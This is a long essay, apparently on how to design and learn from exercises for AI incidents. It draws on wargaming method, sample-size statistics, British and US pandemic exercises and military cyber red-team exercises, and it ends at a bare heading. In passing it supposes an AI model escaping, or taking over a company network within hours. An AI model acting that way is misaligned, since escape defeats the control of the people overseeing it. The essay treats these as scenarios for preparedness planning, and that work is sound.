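The fourth fault can look like skill. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer who played a computer game of warfare at sea with his radars off. When the game switched from two-minute turns to 30-second turns, he knew missiles were on their way, so he turned on the radars and shot at them. Players in an AI exercise could likewise tell that the model is about to act if the facilitator always slows the clock just beforehand.

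Time jumps, like the missing week in Robot Insurgency, are harder to avoid because sessions have to end on schedule. Rubel suggests letting some games stop before meeting every objective and scheduling another that starts where the first stopped. Two morning sessions a month apart may be more useful to an agency than one that skips a week.

Rubel's most basic complaint is that organisers call discussions wargames. His test is whether the report describes events in the game or only what people said. Many tabletop exercises, including RAND's Day After sessions, would come close to failing this test because they produce advice instead of events. That is fine for a session meant to find open questions, as long as the organisers don't claim in the report that the game "demonstrated" something. Weuve and colleagues similarly distinguish "issues raised" from "lessons learned", following the wargame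 designer Peter Perla, a co-author. They think a game can only raise issues.

### What to record

Stephen Downes-Martin estimates that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and disappears unless somebody collects it at once. A discussion at the end of the game recovers some of it, but by then players know what the group decided and may have forgotten that they disagreed.

The organisers should therefore stop play for two minutes before each major discussion and have every player write down a choice and a reason. Notetakers should then record the group's decision, the arguments for it, every request for information with the answer, and everything the control cell did that could have affected the outcome. The notes for one decision in the hospital exercise might look like this.

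| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Private choices, minute 79 | Seven players would disconnect the agent in all 300 hospitals, three only in the eleven with shortages, and two in none. |
| Information requested | One player asks how many hospitals could order by phone. The control cell has no figure and says 40. |
| Intervention, minute 83 | The facilitator reminds the group that 289 hospitals have no shortage. |
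| Group decision, minute 88 | Disconnect the eleven. |
| Reasons given | Five players mention the other 289 hospitals. One says that phone orders could not cover them. |

An analyst who saw only the decision would conclude that the group was cautious. The full notes suggest that most of the players wanted a national cut-off until the facilitator spoke, and that an invented number also counted against the cut-off. A private vote after the discussion would show how many had really changed their minds.

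Small teams can copy the method Lin-Greenberg (2022) used in *Wargame of Drones*. A notetaker with each group recorded its deliberations and final plan, then interviewed the group together, using the same questions for every group. Notetakers have to choose what to write down during a discussion, but recording answers to direct questions takes less interpretation. He also made the full game transcript available, so other researchers can check his reading of it.

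Organisers should write down the rules and the planned analysis before play. According to the Hoover Institution, organisations have changed a game's rules to influence its outcome and leaked the results when that helped their cause. A dated copy makes rule changes easier to detect.

### How much repeated runs can show

Suppose four groups play the escaped-model scenario and all four close the accounts. That is too few groups to show that groups nearly always do this, because the true rate among similar groups could be as low as about 40%. At a rate of 40%, four groups in a row would close the accounts about 2.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). This is just above the 2.5% cutoff for a two-sided 95% interval, the usual standard, so the organisers cannot rule out that rate. The table shows how the lower limit of the interval rises with more groups.

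| Groups, all making the same choice | Lowest true rate that fits the result |
|---|---|
| 4 | 40% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 40 | 91% |

Comparing two versions takes more runs. Suppose 80% of groups close the accounts when they know the model can read their email, and 40% do so when they don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the organisers need roughly 20 to 23 groups per version, depending on the formula, and a few more if they use a stricter exact test. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the organisers would need nearly 100 groups per version.

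With 20 to 23 groups per version, the first comparison would take 40 to 46 runs. RAND held only slightly more than that across all nine scenarios in the year to late 2025, so an organisation with its resources could answer about one such question a year if it gave up nearly all its other runs.

The sample size is the number of groups, not the number of players, because players in one room hear the same answers from the same facilitator and persuade each other. RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players, but they are a sample of four groups. If one former minister in a group makes a good case for waiting, all twelve players may vote to wait.

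Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of players by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the average group size and *r* measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). With 50 players in groups averaging 12.5, the sample is equivalent to about seven independent people if *r* is 0.5, and about 23 if *r* is 0.1. Private choices made before any discussion should have a lower *r*, which is another reason to collect them, though the players have still heard the same briefing.

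### Experiments that change one factor

Most wargames cannot support comparisons. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues note in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-off events without rigorous data collection. In *Next-generation wargames* (2018), Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues proposed using online games to collect large sets of human decisions that other researchers could replicate and analyse. Several teams have since run games in which only one factor differs between groups.

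Lin-Greenberg wanted to know whether losing a drone provokes a weaker response than losing an aircraft with people on board. He recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams, each playing a US military planning cell. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbour allied with the United States. Four teams heard that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three that it had a crew of four, all of whom died. The teams had 30 minutes to write a response plan.

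None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, and all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, this split would occur by chance once in 35 times. Counting the 28 players as if each had decided alone would overstate the evidence, putting the chance at about one in 30 million (assuming four players to a team). Seven teams are enough to suggest the effect is real, but too few to measure its size.

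The teams wrote only their first response, and nobody played Katunia, so Lin-Greenberg did not have to rule on what happened next. This removed one source of bias, but the games could not show whether the crisis would have escalated. The comparison also changed both the kind of aircraft and the number of deaths. A third version in which the crew survived would help separate their effects.

Lin-Greenberg could check his result against other evidence. A survey experiment with military officers supported it, and real events were consistent with it. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone and Russia publicly ignored it, but when Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels. His later book, *The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025), argues that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate. The designer of an escaped-model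 exercise has no comparable real events to check a result against.

Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues' *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) used a much larger sample, 580 players, to study how cyber operations affect nuclear stability. The study varied whether teams had secret access to the enemy's nuclear command system and whether their own system had a weakness. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, contrary to what some theorists had expected. The greater danger came from teams with access to the enemy's system, which became overconfident and attacked enemy nuclear forces more aggressively. Teams with a weakness were also more inclined to delegate or automate the decision to launch. The researchers call the design quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the result. Because the players worked in teams, the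 study also has far fewer than 580 independent decisions.

SIGNAL, an online game, has the most runs. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) uses it to test whether nuclear weapons with smaller or more specialised effects make nuclear war more likely. Three players each run an invented country for five rounds, competing for resources, infrastructure and territory. Two of the players have nuclear weapons. In 209 games these were all high-yield, and in 216 the players also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

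Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of games in both versions. The odds were 2% higher with the extra weapons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even with 425 games, the data were consistent with anything from a one-third decrease in the odds to an increase of more than half. The same researchers also surveyed 208 people about similar crises. About a third recommended nuclear use without the extra weapons, compared with more than 60% when those weapons were available.

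The survey respondents faced no opponent who could strike back, which may explain why the weapons tempted them more. If nearly three-quarters of rounds of the game go nuclear anyway, an extra temptation can't raise the rate as much, and the game doesn't much resemble the world since 1945, where crises have not ended in nuclear war. Reddie and Goldblum recruited many of their players through a university laboratory and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They ask whether teams would decide differently from individuals, which matters for any government exercise.

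SIGNAL needs no adjudicator because its rules fix what each weapon does. A high-yield weapon always destroys six spaces on the map, and a low-yield weapon always destroys one. Designers can write such a rule because physicists know a good deal about what the weapons do. An equally firm rule for an escaped model, such as "the model always keeps one spare copy", would make 400 games comparable but no more realistic.

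The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends experimental games for studying AI in nuclear decisions and compares them with chess, in which strict rules leave plenty of room for creativity. Such games suit questions about how officials react to an AI system's advice, because the players' reactions are what is being studied, but they are much less suited to questions about what a hostile AI would do.

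### When the script changes between runs

In most AI exercises so far, designers revise the story as they learn, as RAND did with Robot Insurgency, unlike in SIGNAL or the drone games. If four runs each use a different script, they are closer to four single runs than to a sample of four.

Such runs can still show that something is possible. If one group of officials spends an hour failing to find anyone with the power to close a cloud account, the agency has reason to investigate, even if it doesn't know how many other groups would fail. A point that comes up in several versions of the script also deserves more attention than one that depends on a particular sentence. But the organisers can say this only if they recorded the changes between versions and none of those changes prompted the point.

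Runs cannot support a rate or a trend if the script changes between them. Suppose nobody in the first two hospital runs thinks of ordering drugs by hand. The designers then add a line about paper forms to the briefing, and both later groups restore manual ordering. It would be true but useless to report that half the groups restored manual ordering, because the two halves had different briefings. It would be worse to report that the later groups were better prepared, because the designers had given them the answer.

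The *Intelligence Rising* designers made a major change in 2023 when they added a new set of policy options, and they sensibly left the games that used the new options out of their analysis. The core rules stayed the same across the remaining 43 games, although facilitators made small adjustments.

War on the Rocks warns that wargames do not validate anything without other analysis, and that they are poorly suited to questions whose answer is a number. With enough runs of one frozen script, the cyber agency could estimate how often groups like these close the accounts, but not whether closing them would stop a real model.

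An agency that can hold only ten runs might use the first four to improve the script, marking every set of notes with a version number, and then leave the script unchanged for the other six. If all six groups made the same choice, the true rate of that choice could still be as low as 54%. If the designers found a serious mistake after the seventh run, they should correct it, start a new version number and count only the last three runs toward the new version.

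## What pandemic exercises foresaw and what was done

Pandemic planners can check how much their exercises helped, because a real pandemic followed. Britain held two relevant exercises in 2016 and the United States held a large one in August 2019, and all three produced detailed reports. COVID-19 resembled what the players had rehearsed but was not the same. Nobody can make this check yet for the escape of an AI model, because no agency has rehearsed one and then had to deal with a real one.

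*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". An exercise can fail because it uses the wrong disease, because it begins after the chance to stop the disease has passed, or because the organisation ignores its findings. A better scenario would help with the first two problems but not the third.

### Exercise Cygnus

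In Exercise Cygnus, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency partnerships and six prisons spent three days in October 2016 responding to a fictional influenza pandemic. Most worked where they would in a real pandemic and communicated by phone and email, so Cygnus was a functional exercise. Ministers and officials held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. According to Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), the published version of the exercise report, the scenario began in week seven of the response. The virus was affecting up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. A vaccine was on order but had not arrived.

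Public Health England, an agency of the health department, judged the emergency structures sound but the country's plans, policies and capability "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Some plans named organisations that no longer existed, and some procedures were known only to people who had worked through the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could look after them. Players considered mass burials and rationing hospital treatment without allowing for how the public might react.

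The agency drew 22 lessons and grouped them under four recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released a government progress table that shows their status as of June 2020.

| Recommendation | What the government had done |
|---|---|
| Write one overall account of who does what in a pandemic | Nothing finished. Officials had paused it to plan for leaving the European Union without a deal. |
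| Prepare emergency legislation | Drafted a bill, which became the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020. |
| Study how the public would react | Reviewed its standby research contracts, widened three of them to cover other dangerous infections, and set up an ethics advisory group. |
| Plan how to move extra resources into hospitals, social care and the handling of deaths | Improved planning for deaths and approved internal papers on hospitals and social care. Guidance for health service staff was unfinished. |

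By its own count, the UK Government had fully addressed eight of the 22 lessons, partly addressed six and was still working on the other eight. Its *Annex A*, published with the exercise report, states that actions on all 22 "have been taken forward". This can be consistent with the count because "taken forward" covers anything from a finished plan to a first meeting. Even "complete" could overstate progress, since the progress table applies it to a lesson about regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers and notes that such meetings were then taking place because of COVID-19.

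Officials dropped some of the most useful ideas before the work began. In February 2017, at its last meeting, a ministerial committee discussed Cygnus and agreed to consider asking people without essential jobs to stay at home, to plan for several kinds of pandemic, and to look at more radical ways of controlling transmission. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, officials left all three out of the work plan they wrote two months later.

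The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which was supposed to carry out the plan, did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, while staff prepared for a no-deal Brexit. Brexit doesn't fully explain the lack of progress, because a senior official had complained in August 2017 that the health department was not committing enough people, and the board had already missed its early 2018 deadline. Ministers told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Brexit planning also helped, because it brought in about 15,000 extra staff and taught the government more about medical supply chains. In a paper later released as the Inquiry's *PPP* (2023), officials proposed postponing a tabletop exercise and holding a national one in 2022.

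### Exercise Alice

Eight months before Cygnus, 32 health officials spent a day on Exercise Alice, which dealt with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS). MERS is caused by a coronavirus, so it is much closer to COVID-19 than the disease in Cygnus was. England's chief medical officer, Sally Davies, commissioned Alice after a MERS outbreak in South Korea, according to her letter of invitation, released by the Welsh Government (2022).

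*The report on Exercise Alice* (Public Health England, 2016) describes a scenario in which sixty travellers return to London and Birmingham from Saudi Arabia, apparently well. Ten days later, three of them go to separate hospitals with flu-like symptoms. The outbreak grows to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts.

The players asked for much of what Britain would lack four years later, including a way to scale up testing, a live database of contacts, and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. They also asked for a paper on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people. All 21 who returned feedback forms agreed that the exercise had achieved its aim. The report ends with a table of 12 actions, but the column for who should carry out each one is blank.

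Accounts differ on what happened next. The UK Health Security Agency, Public Health England's successor, said in reply to an information request (*Freedom of Information requests*, 2022) that staff had developed a testing procedure and used it on an imported case in August 2018. It also pointed to published guidance on contacts and sampling, and said that four of the 12 actions had never been within Public Health England's remit. The Inquiry found that the health department had not produced the South Korea paper or finished planning for quarantine, and had put a separate study of quarantine in East Asia on hold.

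These accounts can be reconciled, because Britain had workable procedures for a handful of imported cases but none for thousands. Local councils would have had to support people in quarantine, but they could not fill the gap because they did not know about it. Their national association first heard of Exercise Alice in the autumn of 2022.

### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. The disease was a new bird flu that passed easily between people. HuffPost, summarising reporting by the New York Times, describes a scenario in which the pandemic began in China, tourists spread it, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. According to the online encyclopaedia article *Crimson Contagion*, the exercise began 47 days after the first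 US case in the scenario, and the final toll was 586,000 deaths.

HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identifies problems that became familiar during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and other supplies, and the main federal disaster fund would probably not be available. American factories could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and imports would not cover the shortage. In the exercise, states closed schools at different times and were unsure how to ask for federal supplies.

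According to HuffPost, the Trump administration took little action on many of these lessons, though it also had little time. The official in charge signed the report's covering message on 9 December 2019, and the report is dated January 2020. The four months after the exercise were perhaps enough to settle which department could give orders to the others, but not to build mask factories.

*Biodefense* (2021) gives better evidence of inaction over a longer period. In this report, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 74 multi-agency exercises on biological incidents between 2009 and 2019. The auditors examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and found long-standing problems. The agencies did not routinely study their results together to find patterns and causes. The auditors chose the reports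 by judgment, so the sample does not show how common each problem was, but somebody could have noticed the pattern well before Crimson Contagion.

### Wrong disease, late start or no action

The three exercises failed in different ways.

| Exercise | Was the disease similar? | Could players try to stop the spread early? | Did the government act on the findings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Partly. Influenza also spreads through the air. | No. Play began in week seven. | On some. The draft law proved useful, but social care planning was unfinished. |
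| Alice | Yes, but the outbreak was small. | Yes. Play began with the first three patients. | On some. Staff prepared for a few cases, not for mass quarantine. |
| Crimson Contagion | Partly, for the same reason as Cygnus. | No. Play began on day 47. | On few, in the months available. |

Basing the exercises on influenza made them somewhat less useful for COVID-19. Two of Cygnus's lessons concerned the supply of flu antivirals, which did not help against a coronavirus. But care homes would have needed staff and nurses masks in either pandemic. Asymptomatic infection, which made COVID-19 so difficult, was also widespread in every influenza pandemic since 1918, according to Hallett's table of past pandemics. Planners who thought only about flu therefore still had reason to ask whether people without symptoms could spread a disease.

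Cygnus's late start explains more of what went wrong in Britain. Before 2020, none of the four nations had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Cygnus was built to test the health department's 2011 influenza strategy, which assumed that containing a new virus would almost certainly be impossible. The strategy planned for half the population to fall ill and 2.5% of those people to die, or up to 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. It contained little about prevention, so the exercise left these measures out and began after prevention had failed.

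Matt Hancock, the health secretary when COVID-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this doctrine was a much bigger error than preparing for flu. He had an obvious interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited when he became responsible for the strategy in July 2018, but the design of Cygnus supports his claim.

The evidence that governments ignored sound findings is mostly that the same ones kept reappearing. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 on the related disease SARS, produced warnings about contact tracing, quarantine, border checks, protective equipment and care homes. A Northern Irish exercise that December led to a call for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread. Players raised many of the same issues in 2016. The Inquiry concluded that exercises and their reports had become an end in themselves. If the government had built a contact-tracing system after Shipshape,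 it would have mattered much less that Cygnus began in week seven.

The Inquiry believes Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises. This judgment is probably right, but it was made with hindsight, and we can't infer from it how many deaths better preparation would have prevented.

### South Korea's exercise in December 2019

On 17 December 2019, two dozen South Korean infectious disease specialists worked through a scenario in which a family catches pneumonia of unknown cause on a trip to China and infects colleagues and medical staff. According to a Reuters report in the Japan Times (2020), the team developed a step-by-step procedure for finding the pathogen and its origin, and the exercise led directly to tools the country used less than a month later. Development Asia's *Tackling COVID-19* dates South Korea's first confirmed case to 19 January 2020 and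 the arrival of tests at local governments to 31 January.

Lee Sang-won, who helped lead the exercise, called the choice of scenario "blind luck" and said the exercise had saved much time in developing tests and identifying cases. The Reuters report, carried by RNZ (2020), goes further and credits the exercise with a key role in slowing the epidemic.

Lee's claim is plausible because the participants were responsible for identifying new viruses, and they left with a procedure they could use without waiting for a committee to adopt it. But Lee was judging his own exercise and gave no estimate of the time saved.

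The larger claim is much weaker because South Korea had been preparing since its MERS outbreak in 2015. It had added isolation beds and a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Its laboratory specialists had been writing procedures for unknown diseases since 2018, and the December exercise was part of that work. Taiwan, which had learned from SARS, also scaled up testing within days. An outbreak that frightens a government into building laboratories probably does more to prepare a country than a day of discussion, though the exercise may have helped South Korea use what it had built.

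The Korean specialists and the British officials in Alice both discussed a coronavirus and how to test for it. The Korean specialists began writing the procedure themselves, while the British officials asked for one but did not specify who should write it.

### Exercise Pegasus

Exercise Pegasus, Britain's next national exercise, corrected two of these faults. Beforehand, the government called it the largest pandemic simulation in the country's history (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency partnerships took part. Players faced a new enterovirus, one of a group of viruses that usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. They dealt with its emergence on 18 September 2025, its containment on 9 October and its mitigation on 30 October, so this time they could try to stop the spread.

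The government says the lessons will apply to a range of diseases. It once made a similar claim about its influenza strategy, which officials summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything".

A tabletop exercise called Solaris, held to prepare for Pegasus, drew complaints from 17 local partnerships about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to the MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. Local responders had also asked for more detailed national guidance after Cygnus.

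In March 2026 the government published a new strategy to replace the one from 2011. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy*, a trade news report, puts the investment behind it at about £1 billion. Pharmacy Business' *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* adds that officials are drafting a law to cover all kinds of pandemic. The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* draws on early findings from Pegasus, COVID-19 and the Inquiry, which had recommended a new strategy more than a year before Pegasus began. It is therefore hard to tell what the exercise alone changed.

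The Inquiry had also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six. Counting from the third day of play, the report was due by the end of January 2026. That month a minister told the House of Lords, in an answer reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus*, that a recovery phase would follow in the summer and the report in the winter. The government can fairly argue that the exercise was not over, but a local planner who took part in September 2025 would wait more than a year for the full findings and could face a real outbreak before then.

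### Event 201 and the risk of publishing

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 in New York on 18 October 2019 with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, streamed it online and published the scenario at once. In the scenario, a fictional coronavirus spread from pigs in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. When COVID-19 appeared about two months later, people on social media claimed that the organisers had known about it or even planned it. In January 2020 the center explained that the exercise was not a prediction and that its death toll did not apply to the real virus.

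A coronavirus was an obvious choice for an exercise after SARS and MERS, both of which the World Health Organization had listed as research priorities in 2017 and 2018. The timing was also unremarkable, because American agencies alone held 74 biological exercises in 11 years, nearly seven a year. An outbreak at almost any time would have followed one within a few months.

AI exercises will probably attract the same suspicion, because so many Day After sessions have been run that the next serious AI incident is likely to resemble at least one of them. Organisers can prepare by publishing a dated note before the exercise that explains why they chose the scenario, which real events it draws on and what other scenarios they considered. Keeping the whole exercise secret would avoid the accusations, but it would repeat the mistake made with Exercise Alice, whose findings never reached the councils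 that needed them.

### What carries over to AI incidents

An agency can check at what point its scenario starts without knowing anything about the next emergency. The cyber agency's escaped-model scenario starts too late, as Cygnus did, because it opens after the model has escaped. Players can learn how to close accounts but not whether anyone could have prevented the escape.

Checking who owns each corrective action is just as easy. Anyone who read the Alice report in 2016 could have seen that the column for owners was empty. The cyber agency could refuse to circulate an after-action report until every action has a named owner and a date, and publish the list so that outsiders can ask about it later.

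Choosing the right kind of emergency to rehearse is much harder for AI than for pandemics. British planners in 2016 had a long record to learn from. Hallett's table lists ten epidemics and pandemics between 1889 and 2016, with their death rates and how they spread. Coronaviruses caused two of the four that began after 2000, which was a good reason to rehearse a coronavirus outbreak on a large scale. No such table exists for escaped models, which strengthens the case for planning around capabilities. British health officials reached a similar view after COVID-19. The health department's top civil servant, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that it had relied too much on plans and was now thinking about flexible capabilities that it could combine to suit the disease.

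Pandemic players also knew roughly which institutions would respond. HHS found that it lacked the power to direct other departments, but it was clearly supposed to lead. In the hospital scenario, it is unclear who should lead, and an AI exercise may have to settle that before it can test anything as specific as Cygnus did.

AI incidents can also move faster than pandemics. Pegasus's designers left three weeks between phases. In 2020, even after years of delay, Britain had 60 days between the Readiness Board's meeting on 23 January and the order to stay at home on 23 March, which was enough time to adapt a draft influenza bill to a different disease. An AI model that can take over a company network in about five hours may leave no time to adapt anything, so officials would need the legal order and the contact list ready beforehand.

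Some AI incidents will develop more slowly. OpenAI had a warning sign roughly six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which is more time than South Korea had between its exercise and its first case, less than five weeks later.

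## What cyber exercises changed

A red team can break into a real computer network if its owner agrees, whereas nobody can test a pandemic plan by releasing a virus. A red-team exercise therefore produces facts as well as opinions, including how long the break-in took and who noticed it. The US military ran one in June 1997, and eighteen months later it had its first joint command for defending computer networks. Both the exercise and a real break-in that came after it contributed to the change.

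### Eligible Receiver 97

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the US military's most senior officers, tested how the Defense Department handles a crisis in a series of exercises called Eligible Receiver. *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97*, a declassified set of their slides, describes the round of 9 to 13 June 1997 as the first large exercise about an attack on the country's information systems. The red team came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own. It played North Korea, Iran and Cuba, which in the scenario wanted to force a change in American policy. A team from several departments had to recommend a response.

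*Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) uses newly declassified papers to show that the exercise also included physical attacks, which earlier accounts missed. The parts of the exercise provide different kinds of evidence.

| Part | How they played it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on power and emergency phone lines in eight cities and on Oahu | As a tabletop exercise, based on known weaknesses | How officials would respond, but not whether the lights would go out |
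| Attacks on military computers and phones | By breaking into real systems | Which systems were open, and who noticed |
| Hijacking and hostage-taking | Partly with role-players, who seized a ship at sea | How commanders cope with physical and computer attacks together, though much of the record is still secret |

Kaplan (2016), in *Inside the NSA's Shockingly Successful Simulated Hack of the U.S. Military*, reports that the NSA's director needed a year to get permission for the break-ins. The Pentagon's chief lawyer doubted that anyone could legally hack military computers, even as a test. NSA lawyers found a 1990 presidential directive that allowed it with the defense secretary's written consent, which he gave. The lawyers' one condition was that the red team use only equipment and software that anyone could buy.

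The 25-member red team spent three and a half months studying the networks. The organisers had set aside two weeks for the exercise, but it was over in four days. On the first day the team got into the command centre that would transmit the president's orders in a war. Many computers had no password, and others used "password" or "12345". When the team couldn't break into the intelligence staff's server, one member rang their office, said he was from the IT department, and was given the password. The team also altered messages, deleted files and jammed phone lines. According to Kaplan, only one person in the department responded effectively, a Marine technical officer in the Pacific who saw his server behaving oddly and unplugged it from the network.

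Kaplan writes that the team penetrated the entire defence network. The Joint Chiefs' slides say only that it intruded into "many computer systems", which is the safer claim. The limit on tools means a foreign intelligence service could probably have done more, and the team's targeting chief said the team used about 30% of what it had. But real attackers would have had to worry about arrest or retaliation.

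The test depended on surprise. Kaplan says that only the people carrying out or monitoring the attack could know about it. One NSA lawyer who knew was investigated for espionage because of his odd hours, and the agency let the investigation continue as cover. But headquarters had more warning than this suggests. On the first morning, the Joint Staff set up a 24-hour crisis team and told the main military commands, the CIA and the State Department that an exercise called Eligible Receiver was under way (Joint Staff, 1997). Those organisations may not have known that their own computers were targets. The response of the people running the servers is a better test of the defences, and most of them never noticed the intruders.

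The red team also found other intruders in the networks, using French internet addresses. Kaplan takes them for foreign spies, and he may be right, but an address only identifies the last computer an attacker passed through.

### From the exercise to a new command

Technical repairs began quickly. The Department of Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, a heavily redacted set of after-action slides, lists visits by technical staff to six commands and agencies between 23 June and 3 July, starting ten days after the exercise ended. The NSA had already handed over 80% of its list of weaknesses and expected to finish the rest by 1 August. The operations staff planned to test the fixes in later exercises. According to the slides, staff were also still restoring systems, which isn't necessary after a tabletop exercise.

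A finding like this is easier to act on than most findings from the pandemic exercises, because a weak password has an owner who can change it, and trying to guess it again will show whether they have.

The organisational faults took longer to fix. The Joint Chiefs concluded in their slides that no structure existed for coordinating the department's defence and that national decisions were too slow to keep up with the attacks. Byron, a Marine general, added in *Observation Report*, his notes from the exercise, that it was hard to tell a series of crimes from a concerted attack on the country, a distinction that determines whether the police or the military should respond. When the new deputy defense secretary, John Hamre, heard the results a few weeks later, he asked the generals and colonels in the room who was in charge of fixing the problem, and nobody could tell him.

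There was still nobody in charge in February 1998, when intruders used a well-known software flaw to get into at least 11 military systems. Officials called the case Solar Sunrise. They feared an Iraqi attack because American troops were on their way to the Persian Gulf and the trail led through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq (National Security Archive, 2023). The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-olds in California, guided by an older teenager in Israel.

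| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 to 13 June 1997 | Eligible Receiver 97 |
| 1 to 26 February 1998 | Solar Sunrise |
| May 1998 | President Clinton issues a directive on protecting critical infrastructure. |
| 23 July 1998 | The Joint Chiefs decide to create a task force for computer network defence. |
| 30 December 1998 | The task force starts work. |
| September 2010 | Its successor hands over to US Cyber Command. |

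The people involved gave different weight to the exercise and the Solar Sunrise intrusions in explaining the task force's origins. Major General John Campbell, its first commander, said that it grew out of the exercise and that Solar Sunrise reinforced awareness of the problem, according to Route Fifty's *DOD set to fight hackers both foreign and domestic* (1999). But Campbell had presented the exercise's results to Hamre, so he may have been inclined to stress it. Healey's *Bullet Background Paper on Computer Network Defense-Joint Task Force (CND-JTF)* (1998), an Air Force paper written while the services were still negotiating, credits both events and names Solar Sunrise first. Kozaryn's *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (1998), a Pentagon news story from that March, calls the intrusions a wake-up call and describes Hamre travelling to Europe to discuss the threat.

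The dates suggest that the Solar Sunrise intrusions determined the timing. The Joint Chiefs decided on the task force 13 months after the exercise but only five months after the intrusions. JTF-GNO, the task force's successor, acknowledged in its official history that in February 1998 "once again no one took charge". The history also dates the president's directive to October 1997, which would make it a response to the exercise alone, but the National Security Archive dates it to May 1998, after both the exercise and the intrusions.

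The exercise probably still mattered. Officials could easily have treated the intrusions as an ordinary crime once the police had caught two schoolboys, but they already had a list of faults from the previous year's exercise. According to the Joint Chiefs' slides, which go through that list, Solar Sunrise confirmed the findings. We can't know whether the intrusions would have led to a command without it.

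The exercise also couldn't settle who should be in charge, and Healey describes months of argument over it. The Navy objected to Air Force officers holding both top posts, and regional commanders saw orders from the task force as meddling. Air Force lawyers wanted a full-time lawyer on the staff, but that draft didn't include one. One option had been to put the agency that ran the department's networks in charge, but it was outside the chain of command and had little influence over the commanders it would have to direct.

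### Whether the same faults return

An exercise repeated every few years should show whether organisers have fixed what went wrong before. GridEx, the largest security exercise for the North American power grid, takes place every two years. Utilities and other organisations spend two days practising their own emergency plans, then executives and officials hold a tabletop exercise.

The recommendations after GridEx VII in 2023 included finding ways to keep voice and data links working and improving coordination between governments and industry in a large crisis. Manny Cancel, who heads the information-sharing centre that runs GridEx, said that lessons are no use "if we don't put them into practice" (Daily Energy Insider, *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*). The executives met again the following March to agree on the recommendations, and by then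 some companies had begun to act on them.

GridEx VIII followed in November 2025, and more than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023 (American Public Power Association, 2025). Communication came up again, and the organisers recommended that reliability coordinators, which oversee the grid across whole regions, work out better ways to communicate with the council through which power industry leaders deal with the government (reprinted in ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says*).

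The later recommendation could point to the same fault as the 2023 one, or to a smaller fault that became visible after the larger one improved. The 2023 recommendation concerned governments and industry in general, while the later one names two particular groups. Many of the participants were also new. To tell which it is, the organisers would have to measure the same thing each time, such as how many minutes pass before the two groups first speak. Their next chance is GridEx IX, which the American Public Power Association expects in 2027.

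The organisers of GridEx VIII also recommended that military bases and power companies work out together how much the bases depend on the grid. The Joint Chiefs had already warned in their slides after Eligible Receiver that military and civilian infrastructure were "highly interdependent". That warning was too general for anyone to act on fully, which may be one reason the issue was still unresolved 28 years later.

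Cyber Storm, a national exercise run by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has the same difficulty. Its third round, in 2010, had a clear use. According to CISA's web page *Cyber Storm*, it tested a new national response plan, which officials intended to refine with the results. The 2024 round simulated attacks on data in the cloud, with food and agriculture as the main victim. The first finding in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024) is that "collective capabilities and shared responsibilities will help ensure cloud security". This doesn't identify what went wrong, so no later exercise could show that anyone has fixed it. If the finding had been that food companies took four hours to reach their cloud provider, the next round could check whether they now took one hour.

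### CISA's exercises on AI incidents

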